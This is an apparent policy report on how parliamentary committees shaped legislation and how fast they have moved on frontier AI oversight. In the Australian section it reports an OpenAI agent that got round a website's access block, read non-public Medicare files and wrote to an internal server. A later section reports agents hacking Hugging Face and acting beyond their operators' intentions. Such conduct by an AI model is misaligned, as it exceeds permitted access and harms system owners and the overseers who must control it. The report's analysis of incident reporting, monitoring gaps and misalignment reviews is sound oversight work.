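The evidence on the merger is fairly convincing, although a change of ministers made it easier for the government to retreat. The committees had powerful allies against the ban on hybrid embryos, including the trade and industry department, the head of the Medical Research Council and the regulator itself. On the day the science committee reported, 223 medical charities and patient groups wrote in protest to the prime minister, Tony Blair, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Flint had already told the committee she was prepared to revise the proposals. Mark Walport, who ran the Wellcome Trust, a large research funder, said in October that the government had listened to "the concerns of the scientific community", in comments collected by the Science Media Centre. The ban might well have failed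 without the committees, but they probably did much to determine what replaced it.

Committees influenced the bill almost entirely before it reached parliament. Health officials had suggested to the science committee that the 1990 act might need updating, and a 2005 report by the committee became the basis for much of the new law. Five of the committee's 11 members rejected that report. Once the bill was before parliament, MPs voted on 17 substantive amendments and defeated each by at least 63 votes.

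The members' expertise also helped. Of the 18 MPs who served on the science committee's three inquiries in this field, 12 had a scientific background, and other members tended to defer to them. Opponents saw this as a fault, and the Christian Medical Fellowship (2007) accused the committee of "patronisingly" dismissing moral concerns.

The science committee wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on bioethics, but Parliament never created one. Stem cell techniques also changed before the law did. In November 2007, scientists in Japan and the United States announced that they had made versatile stem cells from adult human skin cells, and interest in hybrid embryos soon faded.

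### Nuclear waste in France

In the 1980s the French Atomic Energy Commission chose sites to study the burial of highly radioactive waste. It used only technical criteria and ignored local opinion, as the politician Christian Bataille recalled in an interview with Cigéo Mag (2013), a magazine about the burial project. Protests followed, and in 1990 Prime Minister Michel Rocard stopped the drilling and referred the matter to parliament.

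The French parliament turned to its technology assessment office. Such offices usually consist of specialists who advise a legislature, but the French office's members are MPs and senators, so it resembles a standing committee. Most of these offices avoid nuclear waste because it is controversial, but the French one took it on, and Parotte credits it with 33 of the 54 nuclear projects that such offices had recorded.

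Bataille reported for the office in December 1990. He argued that the generations who had benefited from nuclear power should deal with its waste, and that the process should be transparent. He also recommended that the state stop treating burial as already decided and study the alternatives.

The law that followed on 30 December 1991 postponed the choice of a method and ordered research into three options: separating out the longest-lived substances and converting them into less troublesome ones, burying the waste deep underground, and storing it for long periods near the surface. It allowed underground laboratories but no permanent disposal site. It also made the national waste agency independent of the Atomic Energy Commission. The government had to report to parliament on the research every year and present an overall assessment within 15 years, together with a bill if it wanted to build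 a disposal site.

The office completed 23 studies of nuclear waste and safety between 1990 and 2005. The leaders of four party groups in the National Assembly requested the last one, which came out months before the research period ended. In it, the office judged all three methods valid and proposed a timetable. Parliament passed the next law on 28 June 2006, six months before the deadline. It chose deep burial that later generations could reverse, while research into converting the waste continued. The law also required the government to keep a national waste plan and submit it to the office for evaluation. *Ultime rapport de la législature* (Bataille, 2007) describes the office's first such evaluation, which ran to 144 pages.

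The office can claim much of the credit for the content of the 1991 law. Bataille and Birraux, its two main authors on nuclear waste, describe the 1990 report as the law's direct inspiration. They are hardly impartial, but the parliamentary record supports them. Bataille was able both to propose the policy and to help write the law. He steered the government's bill through the National Assembly as rapporteur, the member who presents a committee's findings and amendments to the chamber. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Bataille and Revol, 1991) records that he was then one of two rapporteurs on the joint committee that settled the final text between the two chambers.

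But others had created the opportunity for Bataille and the office. Protesters had made the old policy unworkable, and Rocard had promised that parliament would decide. A similar report five years earlier might have had no effect.

The deadline brought the subject back to parliament under a government of a different party, but it did less to speed up the work. The 2006 law set targets of 2015 for regulators to examine an application for the disposal site and 2025 for the site to open. The waste agency did not apply until January 2023.

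### Facial recognition in Britain

In 2016, British police began testing live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. No statute dealt specifically with the technology, but the government wanted police to continue under existing law. The Home Office later described the legal basis for the technology as "a patchwork of common law, data protection, and human rights legislation" in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*.

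The Commons science committee had been pressing for a policy before the trials. In 2015 it criticised ministers for failing to publish a strategy on biometrics (body measurements that can identify a person), which they had promised by the end of 2013. The government published the strategy in June 2018, and the committee found it inadequate. In July 2019 it called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition, including any further trials, until parliament had passed a law and the government had arranged proper oversight.

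Ministers took 20 months to reply, then said that a comprehensive legal framework already existed. But in August 2020, before that reply, the Court of Appeal had ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force rewrote its policies and resumed using the technology. In March 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee called for legislation on police technology, and ministers again refused. A bill introduced in 2023 would have abolished the post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, but it fell when parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

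The present government began to change course in December 2025 with a public consultation. In a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, 2025), the government said it wanted to support police adoption of the technology with a clearer legal framework. Ministers did not offer to suspend police use while they wrote the law.

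The Home Office published its conclusions on 4 November 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it promises a statute covering the police and other public bodies, and a new independent body to monitor compliance. According to its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), that body could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology if the force broke the rules. The Home Office concedes in the same announcement that the existing requirements form "a vast patchwork system", which is close to what the science committee argued in 2019.

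Two weeks later, Parliament still had no bill to examine. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail. He asked which safeguards would be in the act and which in a code of practice, what tests the police would have to meet before using the technology, and whether the new body would have enough money. On 25 November, in *New inquiry* (2026), the Commons Home Affairs Committee announced another investigation of police technology, including live facial recognition.

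Meanwhile, the police used the technology more widely. The government paid £11 million to triple the number of vans equipped for live facial recognition, and a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months. Ministers could reasonably say that a moratorium would have prevented those arrests. But this wider use also means parliament will be writing rules for an established practice, which is harder to restrict than a trial.

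The committees seem to have caused little of this. The moratorium never happened, and the government made its detailed promise of a law more than seven years after the science committee asked for one. The Home Office credits its consultation, a survey of 3,920 adults and meetings with interested groups. A court ruling, campaigners, successive commissioners and a change of government also played a part. The committees may have helped to keep a law under discussion, but if so their influence was slow and cannot be measured.

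### Online harms in Britain

In October 2017 the government proposed a voluntary code of practice for social media companies, along with a levy to pay for online safety work. By May 2018 it had decided that voluntary measures were not enough and announced that it would legislate.

The Commons culture committee opened an inquiry into "fake news" in January 2017, stopped for an election and resumed that September. The inquiry became far more prominent in March 2018, when newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief executive refused to give evidence. In an interim report in July 2018 and a final one in February 2019, the committee called for legal liability for technology companies that failed to act on harmful content. In the final report, it also called for a compulsory code of ethics enforced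 by an independent regulator.

A new law took much longer than the inquiry:

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Culture committee opens its inquiry | January 2017 | – |
| Culture committee's final report | February 2019 | 25 months |
| Government White Paper | April 2019 | 2 months |
| Draft bill | May 2021 | 25 months |
| Joint committee's report on the draft | December 2021 | 7 months |
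| Bill introduced | March 2022 | 3 months |
| Online Safety Act becomes law | October 2023 | 19 months |
| First main safety duties take effect | March 2025 | 17 months |

The joint committee worked for only about five months. Most of the delay came while ministers prepared legislation, parliament debated it and the regulator wrote the detailed codes.

The White Paper proposed an independent regulator and a duty of care, a legal duty on companies to protect their users from harm. It came out so soon after the culture committee's final report that officials must have written most of it beforehand. They could have drawn on the committee's interim report, but the government had already announced that it would legislate when that report appeared. The idea of a duty of care came more from the law professor Lorna Woods and the former civil servant William Perrin, who had developed it for a charity.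 Pressure also grew in early 2019 because of public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm online. The culture committee strengthened the case for a regulator, but ministers would probably have proposed one without it.

The joint committee's effect is easier to trace because the draft bill can be compared with the later version. For example, the committee wanted the bill to cover fraudulent paid advertising and all pornography sites, and the government added both. Other committees and campaigners had asked for the same changes, so the joint committee was not solely responsible for them. Its chair, Damian Collins, had also led the culture committee's inquiry, so experience from that inquiry carried over even though the joint committee was temporary.

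Parliament created the regulator that the culture committee wanted but gave it little power over disinformation, the problem the committee had set out to investigate. The act makes it an offence to send a message one knows to be false with the intention of causing its likely audience more than trivial psychological or physical harm, and it requires platforms to deal with illegal foreign interference. It does not cover most false but lawful content shown to adults, because in November 2022 ministers dropped the planned duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults. In July 2025, eight years after the culture committee took up the subject, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the act did not protect people from misinformation.

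### Conditions that helped committees

| Case | Early committee report | Resulting statute | Time between them | Was the government already planning a law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid embryos | April 2007 | November 2008 | 19 months | Yes |
| French nuclear waste | December 1990 | December 1991 | 1 year | It had asked parliament to decide |
| Online harms | July 2018 | October 2023 | 5 years 3 months | Yes |
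| Facial recognition | July 2019 | None yet | More than 7 years so far | Not until 2025 |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failure is whether the government already intended to legislate. When ministers have decided to pass a law, they can adopt a committee's idea without losing much politically, especially before they have published a final bill. Former ministers told Goodwin and Bates this. Persuading a government that doesn't want a law is much harder, and none of the four cases shows a committee doing so quickly.

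Having a regulator mattered less than one might expect. The fertility authority helped greatly because it had licensed embryo research for years, wanted to license the new kind and said so publicly. Facial recognition also had a commissioner, who could review police practice and advise ministers but could not stop anyone. His predecessors' warnings gave the science committee good evidence but did not make ministers act. A committee probably gains more from a regulator that already has strong powers, since parliament can then extend a working system.

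A narrow request seems to shorten the work once a government is willing to act, but it doesn't seem to make a government willing. The embryo and nuclear waste laws each dealt with a limited set of activities and took less than two years, while the Online Safety Act covered subjects ranging from terrorism to pornography and took more than five. Ministers rejected the call for a moratorium on facial recognition, even though it was also narrow.

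It also matters who would lose out. The science committee asked the government to forbid less, and the scientists who would have to obey the new rules supported it. The Home Office was asked to give up a tool that it and the police valued. A committee that wants compulsory tests for frontier AI is closer to the second case, because it wants to restrict powerful organisations that ministers hope will bring investment.

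Goodwin and Bates list five conditions that helped in the embryo case: formal scrutiny of a draft bill, a long timetable, early and sustained committee work, little public controversy and technical subject matter. An AI bill could meet the first three if ministers chose to publish a draft, and it would be technical. But AI now attracts far more political attention than embryo research did in 2007, so members may be less willing to defer to a few specialists. A long timetable would also be a serious drawback in a field where models change within months.

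### Laws with fixed review dates

Of the four cases, only the French one had a decision date set by law. Other laws suggest that such a date works best when ignoring it has consequences.

France's bioethics laws of 1994 required parliament to re-examine one of them within five years, after an evaluation by the same technology assessment office. Parliament completed that revision in 2004, about five years late. It also missed the next two review dates, finishing in 2011 and 2021. The old rules stayed in force each time, so a government could postpone the debate without much difficulty.

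Britain took a stricter approach in the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014, which let the government require telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. Parliament passed it in a few days but made its powers expire at the end of 2016, so the government had to return with a replacement. Three parliamentary committees examined the draft, and the new law received royal assent in November 2016, a month before the old powers expired.

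An expiry date would be risky in a law on frontier AI. If parliament failed to agree on a replacement, developers' safety duties would end, so companies that disliked those duties would have reason to delay the replacement. Parliament could reverse this incentive by making stricter duties begin automatically on a fixed date unless both Houses voted for something else. Those who wanted weaker rules would then have to persuade both Houses before that date. Legislators can still move the date, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI, but only openly and by a vote.

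With a fixed date, committee members also know years in advance when ministers will need evidence and can plan their inquiries to match, as the French office did in 2005. The Online Safety Act requires a ministerial review between two and five years after its main duties take effect, which gives British committees a similar opportunity.

### What the statutes mean for the case against a statute

In all three successes, the committee's lasting achievement was binding legislation that others then enforced. The embryo committee needed a law because the government was about to ban the research and the regulator's existing powers were in doubt. The French office wanted a timetable that would outlast the government of the day, and the culture committee wanted duties that companies could not refuse.

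Committees may still achieve smaller changes without a statute. The four cases all concern large policy changes, and smaller ones, such as persuading a department to publish more information, seldom become case studies. But people who say that standing committees could replace an AI law are relying on them to achieve large changes.

Facial recognition is the closest test of that claim, because Britain did for years what supporters of committee oversight recommend for AI. It relied on existing laws instead of a specific statute, a commissioner and a data protection regulator oversaw the technology, and committees in both Houses asked well-informed questions. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) complains that the technology nevertheless "proliferated" among police forces and private companies. The campaign group opposes much of this use,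 but ministers who support it have also concluded that a law should replace the existing arrangements.

A committee should also find it easier to influence police forces than AI companies. Police forces are public bodies that depend on public money, and the home secretary has to answer to parliament for policing policy, while no minister has to answer for the decisions of OpenAI or Anthropic.

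## How fast committees have moved on AI

The Commons science committee asked for a law on facial recognition in 2019, and there is still no such law. Delays like that matter more for frontier AI, because developers release more capable models every few months. A committee can ask questions within weeks and report within months, but the government decides when to act, and that can take years. Each stage should therefore be timed separately.

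The fullest evidence comes from Australia, whose parliament has held two broad inquiries into AI since 2024. A serious accident with an AI agent became known during the second inquiry.

### Australia's first inquiry

The Australian Senate set up a temporary committee on AI on 26 March 2024, and the committee finished its inquiry eight months later. It published an interim report in October, mainly about AI's effects on democracy, and its final report on 26 November, according to the Copyright Agency (2024), which represents Australian authors and publishers.

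iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* quotes the committee's main request, which was for "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI". The law would list some of these uses explicitly but leave room for others.

The government tabled its reply on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months later, against a Senate target of three months. A federal election in May 2025 interrupted the work, but the same party stayed in office, so the election explains only part of the delay. Consultation may explain more of it. According to the Australian Government, the industry department prepared the reply with 21 other departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the federal police and the electoral commission.

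By then ministers had settled the main issue. Their National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws, and the reply repeated that position four months later. The reply dealt with seven of the final report's 13 recommendations together, in one part on safety and regulation. It also described a new AI Safety Institute, funded with A$29.8 million over four years, which would test frontier models and advise ministers but "will not be a regulator".

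Officials had the committee's report for a year before they published the plan, so the evidence may have influenced it. But the formal reply came too late to prompt a debate about the decision, and the committee that might have challenged it had disbanded.

### Australia's second inquiry

Less than five months after that reply, on 20 August 2026, both chambers resolved to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, another temporary committee. The opposition proposed the committee (Liberal Party of Australia, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*), and the government agreed. *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's briefing for businesses (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), lists 13 areas in the committee's remit, ranging from national security to copyright. The public had until 14 September to submit evidence, and the committee had to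 report by 30 November.

On 12 October, 53 days after its creation, the committee sent advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in a letter that the government was accused of vetting, as The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises the advice. The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Companies wanting to train models in Australia would have to give the security agencies early access to new ones. The committee also asked for an immediate review of how the government protected its own data.

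The same letter proposed an ongoing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and rapidly review new regulation when necessary. The final report, which the committee had published by 24 November, expands this into a proposal for a new parliamentary committee dedicated to AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It is the second such proposal from an Australian committee in two years, after the audit committee's in 2025.

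The report contains more than 40 recommendations. The committee supported an AI safety regulator, payment for creators whose work developers use in training, and earlier consultation with employees before employers introduce AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* notes that the committee also wanted more data centres, computing capacity reserved for domestic use, and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia.

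The inquiry finished in 96 days, which is very fast by parliamentary standards. It made roughly one recommendation for every two days it ran, which left little time to test them. Some, such as awareness campaigns for small businesses, need little testing. The proposal to put independent experts inside foreign companies raises harder questions about who would pay them, what they could see and whether the companies would agree.

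### The June breach and the planned regulator

An accident on 18 June 2026, two months before the second inquiry began, shaped that inquiry. An OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria when the site blocked its access. It found a way around the block, read files that were not public and wrote others to an internal server. OpenAI was using the model only for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached medical records.

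OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, through a public mailbox. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, took five more days to tell the national cyber security centre. The government therefore did not know about the breach when parliament created the joint committee in August, and the deadline for written evidence passed only four days after OpenAI's message.

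A committee can't ask about an accident that nobody has disclosed. OpenAI told the government about the breach roughly 12 weeks after it happened. The committee then moved quickly, and by early October, about four weeks later, it had questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI may not have noticed this breach immediately, and the breach might not have met the code's definition. Even so, a reporting duty with a short deadline could have saved more time than any change to the committee's own procedures. Kwon said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework in Australia.

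On 10 November the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator, only seven months after telling the Senate that existing laws would remain the basis of its approach. The announcement came 29 days after the joint committee's letter, but the letter may not have prompted it, since Xinhua's summary of the letter mentions independent experts and early access to models, not a regulator. The committee's final report did support a regulator, but it came two weeks after Albanese's announcement, which the committee acknowledged.

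Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of AI-related cyber risks on 10 November. The June breach had prompted that review, so the review was not a separate cause. Its published recommendations did less than a regulator would. Under one, the government would consider making companies report dangerous behaviour by AI agents within a fixed time, and under another, agencies would examine a possible offence of failing to prevent harm by a model, but neither creates a duty. This may be why ministers could accept the whole list two months after they heard about the breach, when the Senate had waited 16 months for an answer to its far more demanding request.

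The breach is the most likely reason for the regulator, and iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* also presents the plan as following it. But the government had started changing its policy before it knew of the breach. Webb and colleagues reported in late August that it had announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, signalled mandatory standards for AI and said it expected to bring legislation to parliament early in 2027. At that point, it had ruled out a single regulatory framework for the whole economy. The breach probably gave ministers a strong reason to add a regulator to a plan they already had.

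The committee may still have made that decision easier. The opposition had proposed the inquiry and supplied one of its co-chairs, Senator Jonno Duniam, so attacking a regulator close to what the committee had advised would have been awkward for the opposition. This kind of help is real but hard to measure. It fits the pattern in embryo research and online safety, where committees did best after ministers had decided to legislate.

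### Questions about the Hugging Face hack

The July hack by OpenAI's agents is a better test of how soon legislators start asking questions, because it became public much sooner.

American legislators wrote first, on 10 August, when Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but by 2 September Casar had decided that neither had been open enough (Office of Representative Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Senators from both parties then sent OpenAI separate inquiries (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. He also called it reckless to continue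 the tests after OpenAI had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

Chi Onwurah, who chairs Britain's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September. She asked about incident reporting, voluntary commitments, what the government had discussed with developers about keeping AI systems contained, and how confident it was in the developers' pre-release tests. She requested a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it.

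The following Monday, the minister told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), that agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions in several cases over the summer, including at least one reported by the government's own AI Security Institute. Such a statement usually takes longer than a weekend to prepare, so Onwurah's letter probably did not cause it. Publicity about the accidents is a simpler explanation for both the letter and the statement.

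Onwurah's letter had also questioned whether Matt Clifford could chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, while working for Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied on that point on 18 September and left the questions about AI safety for Narayan to answer separately.

The part of the letter about Clifford had by then produced the quickest result of any committee intervention described here. Officials had known about his new job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August that would let him stay. The job became public on 2 September, Onwurah wrote on 4 September, and Clifford decided on 6 September to resign, though he agreed to remain until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. He said he did not want his role at Anthropic to distract from ARIA's work. Press attention may have mattered as much as the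 letter. Some requests also succeed quickly because one person can settle the matter, as Clifford could by resigning, without a bill, a budget or agreement between departments.

Another committee chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September. The minister replied within a week, but his answer contained very little. He enclosed a newspaper article he had written and did not commit to legislation.

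Legislators can ask questions quickly without a standing committee or a statute. Casar and Hawley could write as soon as they chose to, while the EU's AI Office, despite its legal powers, sent its formal requests about these accidents only in October. A standing committee is more useful at the next step, because it can follow an unsatisfactory reply with a public hearing and a report without first asking parliament to create it.

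### How long committees take to report

The time from opening an inquiry to publishing its main report varies widely:

| Inquiry | Opened | Reported | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Commons, governance of AI | October 2022 | 28 May 2024 | 19 months |
| Australian Senate, adoption of AI | 26 March 2024 | 26 November 2024 | 8 months |
| British Commons, AI in financial services | 3 February 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 11½ months |
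| British Lords, AI and copyright | 3 November 2025 | 6 March 2026 | 4 months |
| Australian joint committee on AI | 20 August 2026 | By 24 November 2026 | 3 months |

The dates for finance and copyright come from parliament's records of the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) and the Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). Five inquiries are too few to show whether committees are getting faster. The Australian joint committee finished first despite having the broadest subject, ahead of the Lords committee, whose narrow subject should have saved time.

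A fixed deadline probably explains the Australian result better. Parliament gave the joint committee just over three months, and it used nearly all of that time. British committees usually set their own timetables, so members can keep adding hearings. But a deadline does not guarantee speed. The Canadian Senate gave its Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology almost 15 months, from 2 October 2025 to 31 December 2026, to report on data governance, safety and the social effects of AI.

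That committee was one of several in Canada studying AI at the same time. Dividing the subject lets each committee study its own part closely and begin without waiting for another to finish. But companies and officials may have to give similar evidence several times, and ministers can choose among inconsistent recommendations.

The temporary Australian committee was faster than any standing committee in the table, which weakens the case for permanent committees on grounds of speed. Temporary committees have one subject and a reason to finish. However, the table measures time only from when parliament creates the committee, so it leaves out the time politicians spend agreeing to create it. A standing committee can also use what it already knows.

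The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report on AI safety in autumn 2026, four weeks after questioning the four companies, and published it eight days later. It could work that fast partly because it had been taking evidence on AI and the workforce since at least April, some of which the report cites. The report also cites a speech that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, gave on the day of the company hearing. On the day the report appeared, the committee called for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure an international convention on AI safety.

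The joint committee's proposal in Australia would combine the two designs. A permanent committee would follow AI continuously and carry out rapid reviews when the government introduced new rules. To keep these reviews rapid, parliament could give each one a deadline, as it did for the temporary committee.

### What elections, recesses and reorganisations interrupt

An election brought the slowest inquiry in the table to a close. The Commons science committee began its work on the governance of AI in October 2022. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called an election on 22 May 2024. The committee agreed its report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2024), the next day and published it on 28 May, two days before parliament dissolved.

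If the members had needed another week, the draft would not have been published. They were able to publish the report but could not question ministers about it. A new government, from a different party, replied in January 2025, 27 months after the inquiry opened and more than seven months after the report, instead of the usual two. In November 2026 the business committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

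An election can also help a committee, because new ministers have no need to defend the old policy. Labour had less reason than its predecessor to reject the idea of legislation. But a committee cannot plan for this, and a new parliament takes months to fill its committees.

Recesses delay committees by weeks rather than months. Byrne planned his hearing on AI security for parliament's return after its autumn break, so the companies did not appear until 13 October. Chairs and ministers can still write letters during a recess, but public hearings usually wait until it ends. The Canadian Senate reduced part of this problem by letting its committee give a finished report to the clerk when the Senate is not sitting, which counts as presenting it to the chamber.

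Changes in the structure of government are harder to foresee, and one was under way when Onwurah sent her letter. On 14 September, four days before the reply was due, the Commons was to vote on the changes that cut back her committee's remit, according to Research Agenda. The committee spent the next morning questioning six witnesses about the closure of the science department. This was reasonable, since the closure affected AI policy, but it left less time for the accidents. Scrutiny continued because the business committee then took up the same questions, but it might have stopped in a parliament without a second interested committee.

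### Committee time and model time

OpenAI's main releases came about four months apart, with the full version of o1 in December 2024, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If the Australian government had met the Senate's three-month target, it would have replied between o1 and o3, but it replied nearly eight months after GPT-5. The British governance inquiry opened earlier, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its members had to learn about an entirely new kind of product while taking evidence.

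Capability is a more informative measure than release dates, because some new models are much better than the last and others barely differ. In his September statement, Narayan cited AI Security Institute tests in which the length of the longest cyber tasks that leading models could finish reliably had doubled every five months since late 2024. Over *t* months, that trend multiplies the length by 2^(*t*/5).

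The Treasury Committee's inquiry lasted eleven and a half months, in which time the length of these tasks would have grown about fivefold. It would have grown about ninefold during the 16 months the Australian government took to answer the Senate. If the trend continued, it grew by about half during the joint committee's three months. These figures may be too low for 2026, since Narayan said that most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend. They also cover only one kind of ability, and a model's danger does not increase in proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete.

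Even the fastest inquiry will therefore describe models that are no longer the newest. How much this matters depends on what the committee recommends. Advice about a particular model's abilities can become obsolete before a minister reads it, but a recommendation that developers report accidents, or that a regulator be able to stop a deployment, is just as useful for later models. Most of the ten gaps the business committee identified are of this more durable kind.

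The Australian Senate's request for legislation was fairly durable too, but its emphasis on high-risk uses has become dated. A law built mainly around how people use AI might not have covered the June breach, because OpenAI had not released the model. The temporary committee had finished its work 19 months before the breach, whereas a standing committee could have revised the recommendation as new kinds of accident appeared.

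If the Australian government keeps to its timetable, legislation on AI will reach parliament in early 2027, almost three years after the Senate began its inquiry. The two committees worked for about 11 months of that time. If each had taken half as long, Australia would have had their recommendations sooner but not necessarily a law, because acting on the recommendations would still have depended on ministers.

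## What committees can find out and understand

Even a committee that reports within three months needs evidence about the risk. Developers hold many of the important facts about frontier AI, and members and their staff often lack the technical skill to interpret what they obtain. Closed hearings or legal rights of access could give committees more information, but they would still need people with the skill to interpret it.

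### Facts that developers hold

To judge how dangerous the newest models are, a committee would need test results for unreleased models, records of incidents in which models did something unauthorised, and details of how developers test and monitor their systems. Some of this is public, mostly because companies chose to publish it.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, but the company removed parts of the text before publication. California's SB 53 exempts from public records requests the risk summaries that large developers must send to the state.

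Companies also publish accounts of incidents but keep the original records on their own computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard these records are to search. The company's July review found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) from tests with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The company found no other case as serious.

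A committee that questioned Anthropic on 1 August could have received an honest answer that was wrong. The company discovered its mistake only because it was preparing records for outsiders. A committee may therefore benefit from asking for original records, even if its staff could never read most of them.

Developers and outside testers publish many of their test methods, but governments don't always publish theirs. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the White House decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable because a developer could train a model to do well on a test it knew in advance, and a detailed test of weapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon.

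### What the public version left out

Anthropic concluded in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had withheld from the public version.

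A committee that relied on the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring. METR published the review on 20 October, two weeks after the Australian joint committee heard from Anthropic and one week after the British business committee did, so neither could use it at the hearing. The British members still had about three weeks before agreeing their report, long enough to ask Anthropic privately for the missing examples.

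Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic removed far more from METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic took out more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

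According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's wording also differed between the two versions of its report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but a legislator who read only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

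METR states in each of these reviews whether the company removed anything and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. Committees could ask for the same statement whenever a company gives them an edited document. This would take almost no effort, and members would know where to press further.

### Closed hearings and protection for witnesses

British committees can already take evidence in private, which would give a company less reason to withhold results that might help a rival. Members could also promise to keep commercial secrets. Information about weapons, or about weaknesses in government computer systems, is harder to share because MPs on an ordinary committee do not go through security vetting.

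Britain deals with secret intelligence through a separate body, the Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both Houses, and parliament appoints them. A 2013 act lets them see classified material, although the prime minister can have sensitive passages removed from their reports. A committee on AI could set up a small group on similar terms, with vetted staff.

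But members can't use what they learn in private to embarrass a company in public, which is one of the few ways a committee can apply pressure. They also can't ask an outside specialist whether the company's explanation makes sense, so a committee that takes more evidence in private needs more experts on its own staff.

Former employees can tell a committee things their company leaves out. Some testified to the British business committee in October, and others appeared before New York City Council on 5 October. A former OpenAI researcher warned the council that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

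British law gives witnesses fairly strong protection. Nobody can sue them for what they tell a committee, and an 1892 act makes it an offence to punish someone for giving evidence. But many of the most useful witnesses live in California, where a British committee could do little to stop an employer from dismissing them or enforcing a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities, but does not mention foreign parliaments. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because they have not seen the models their company built after they left.

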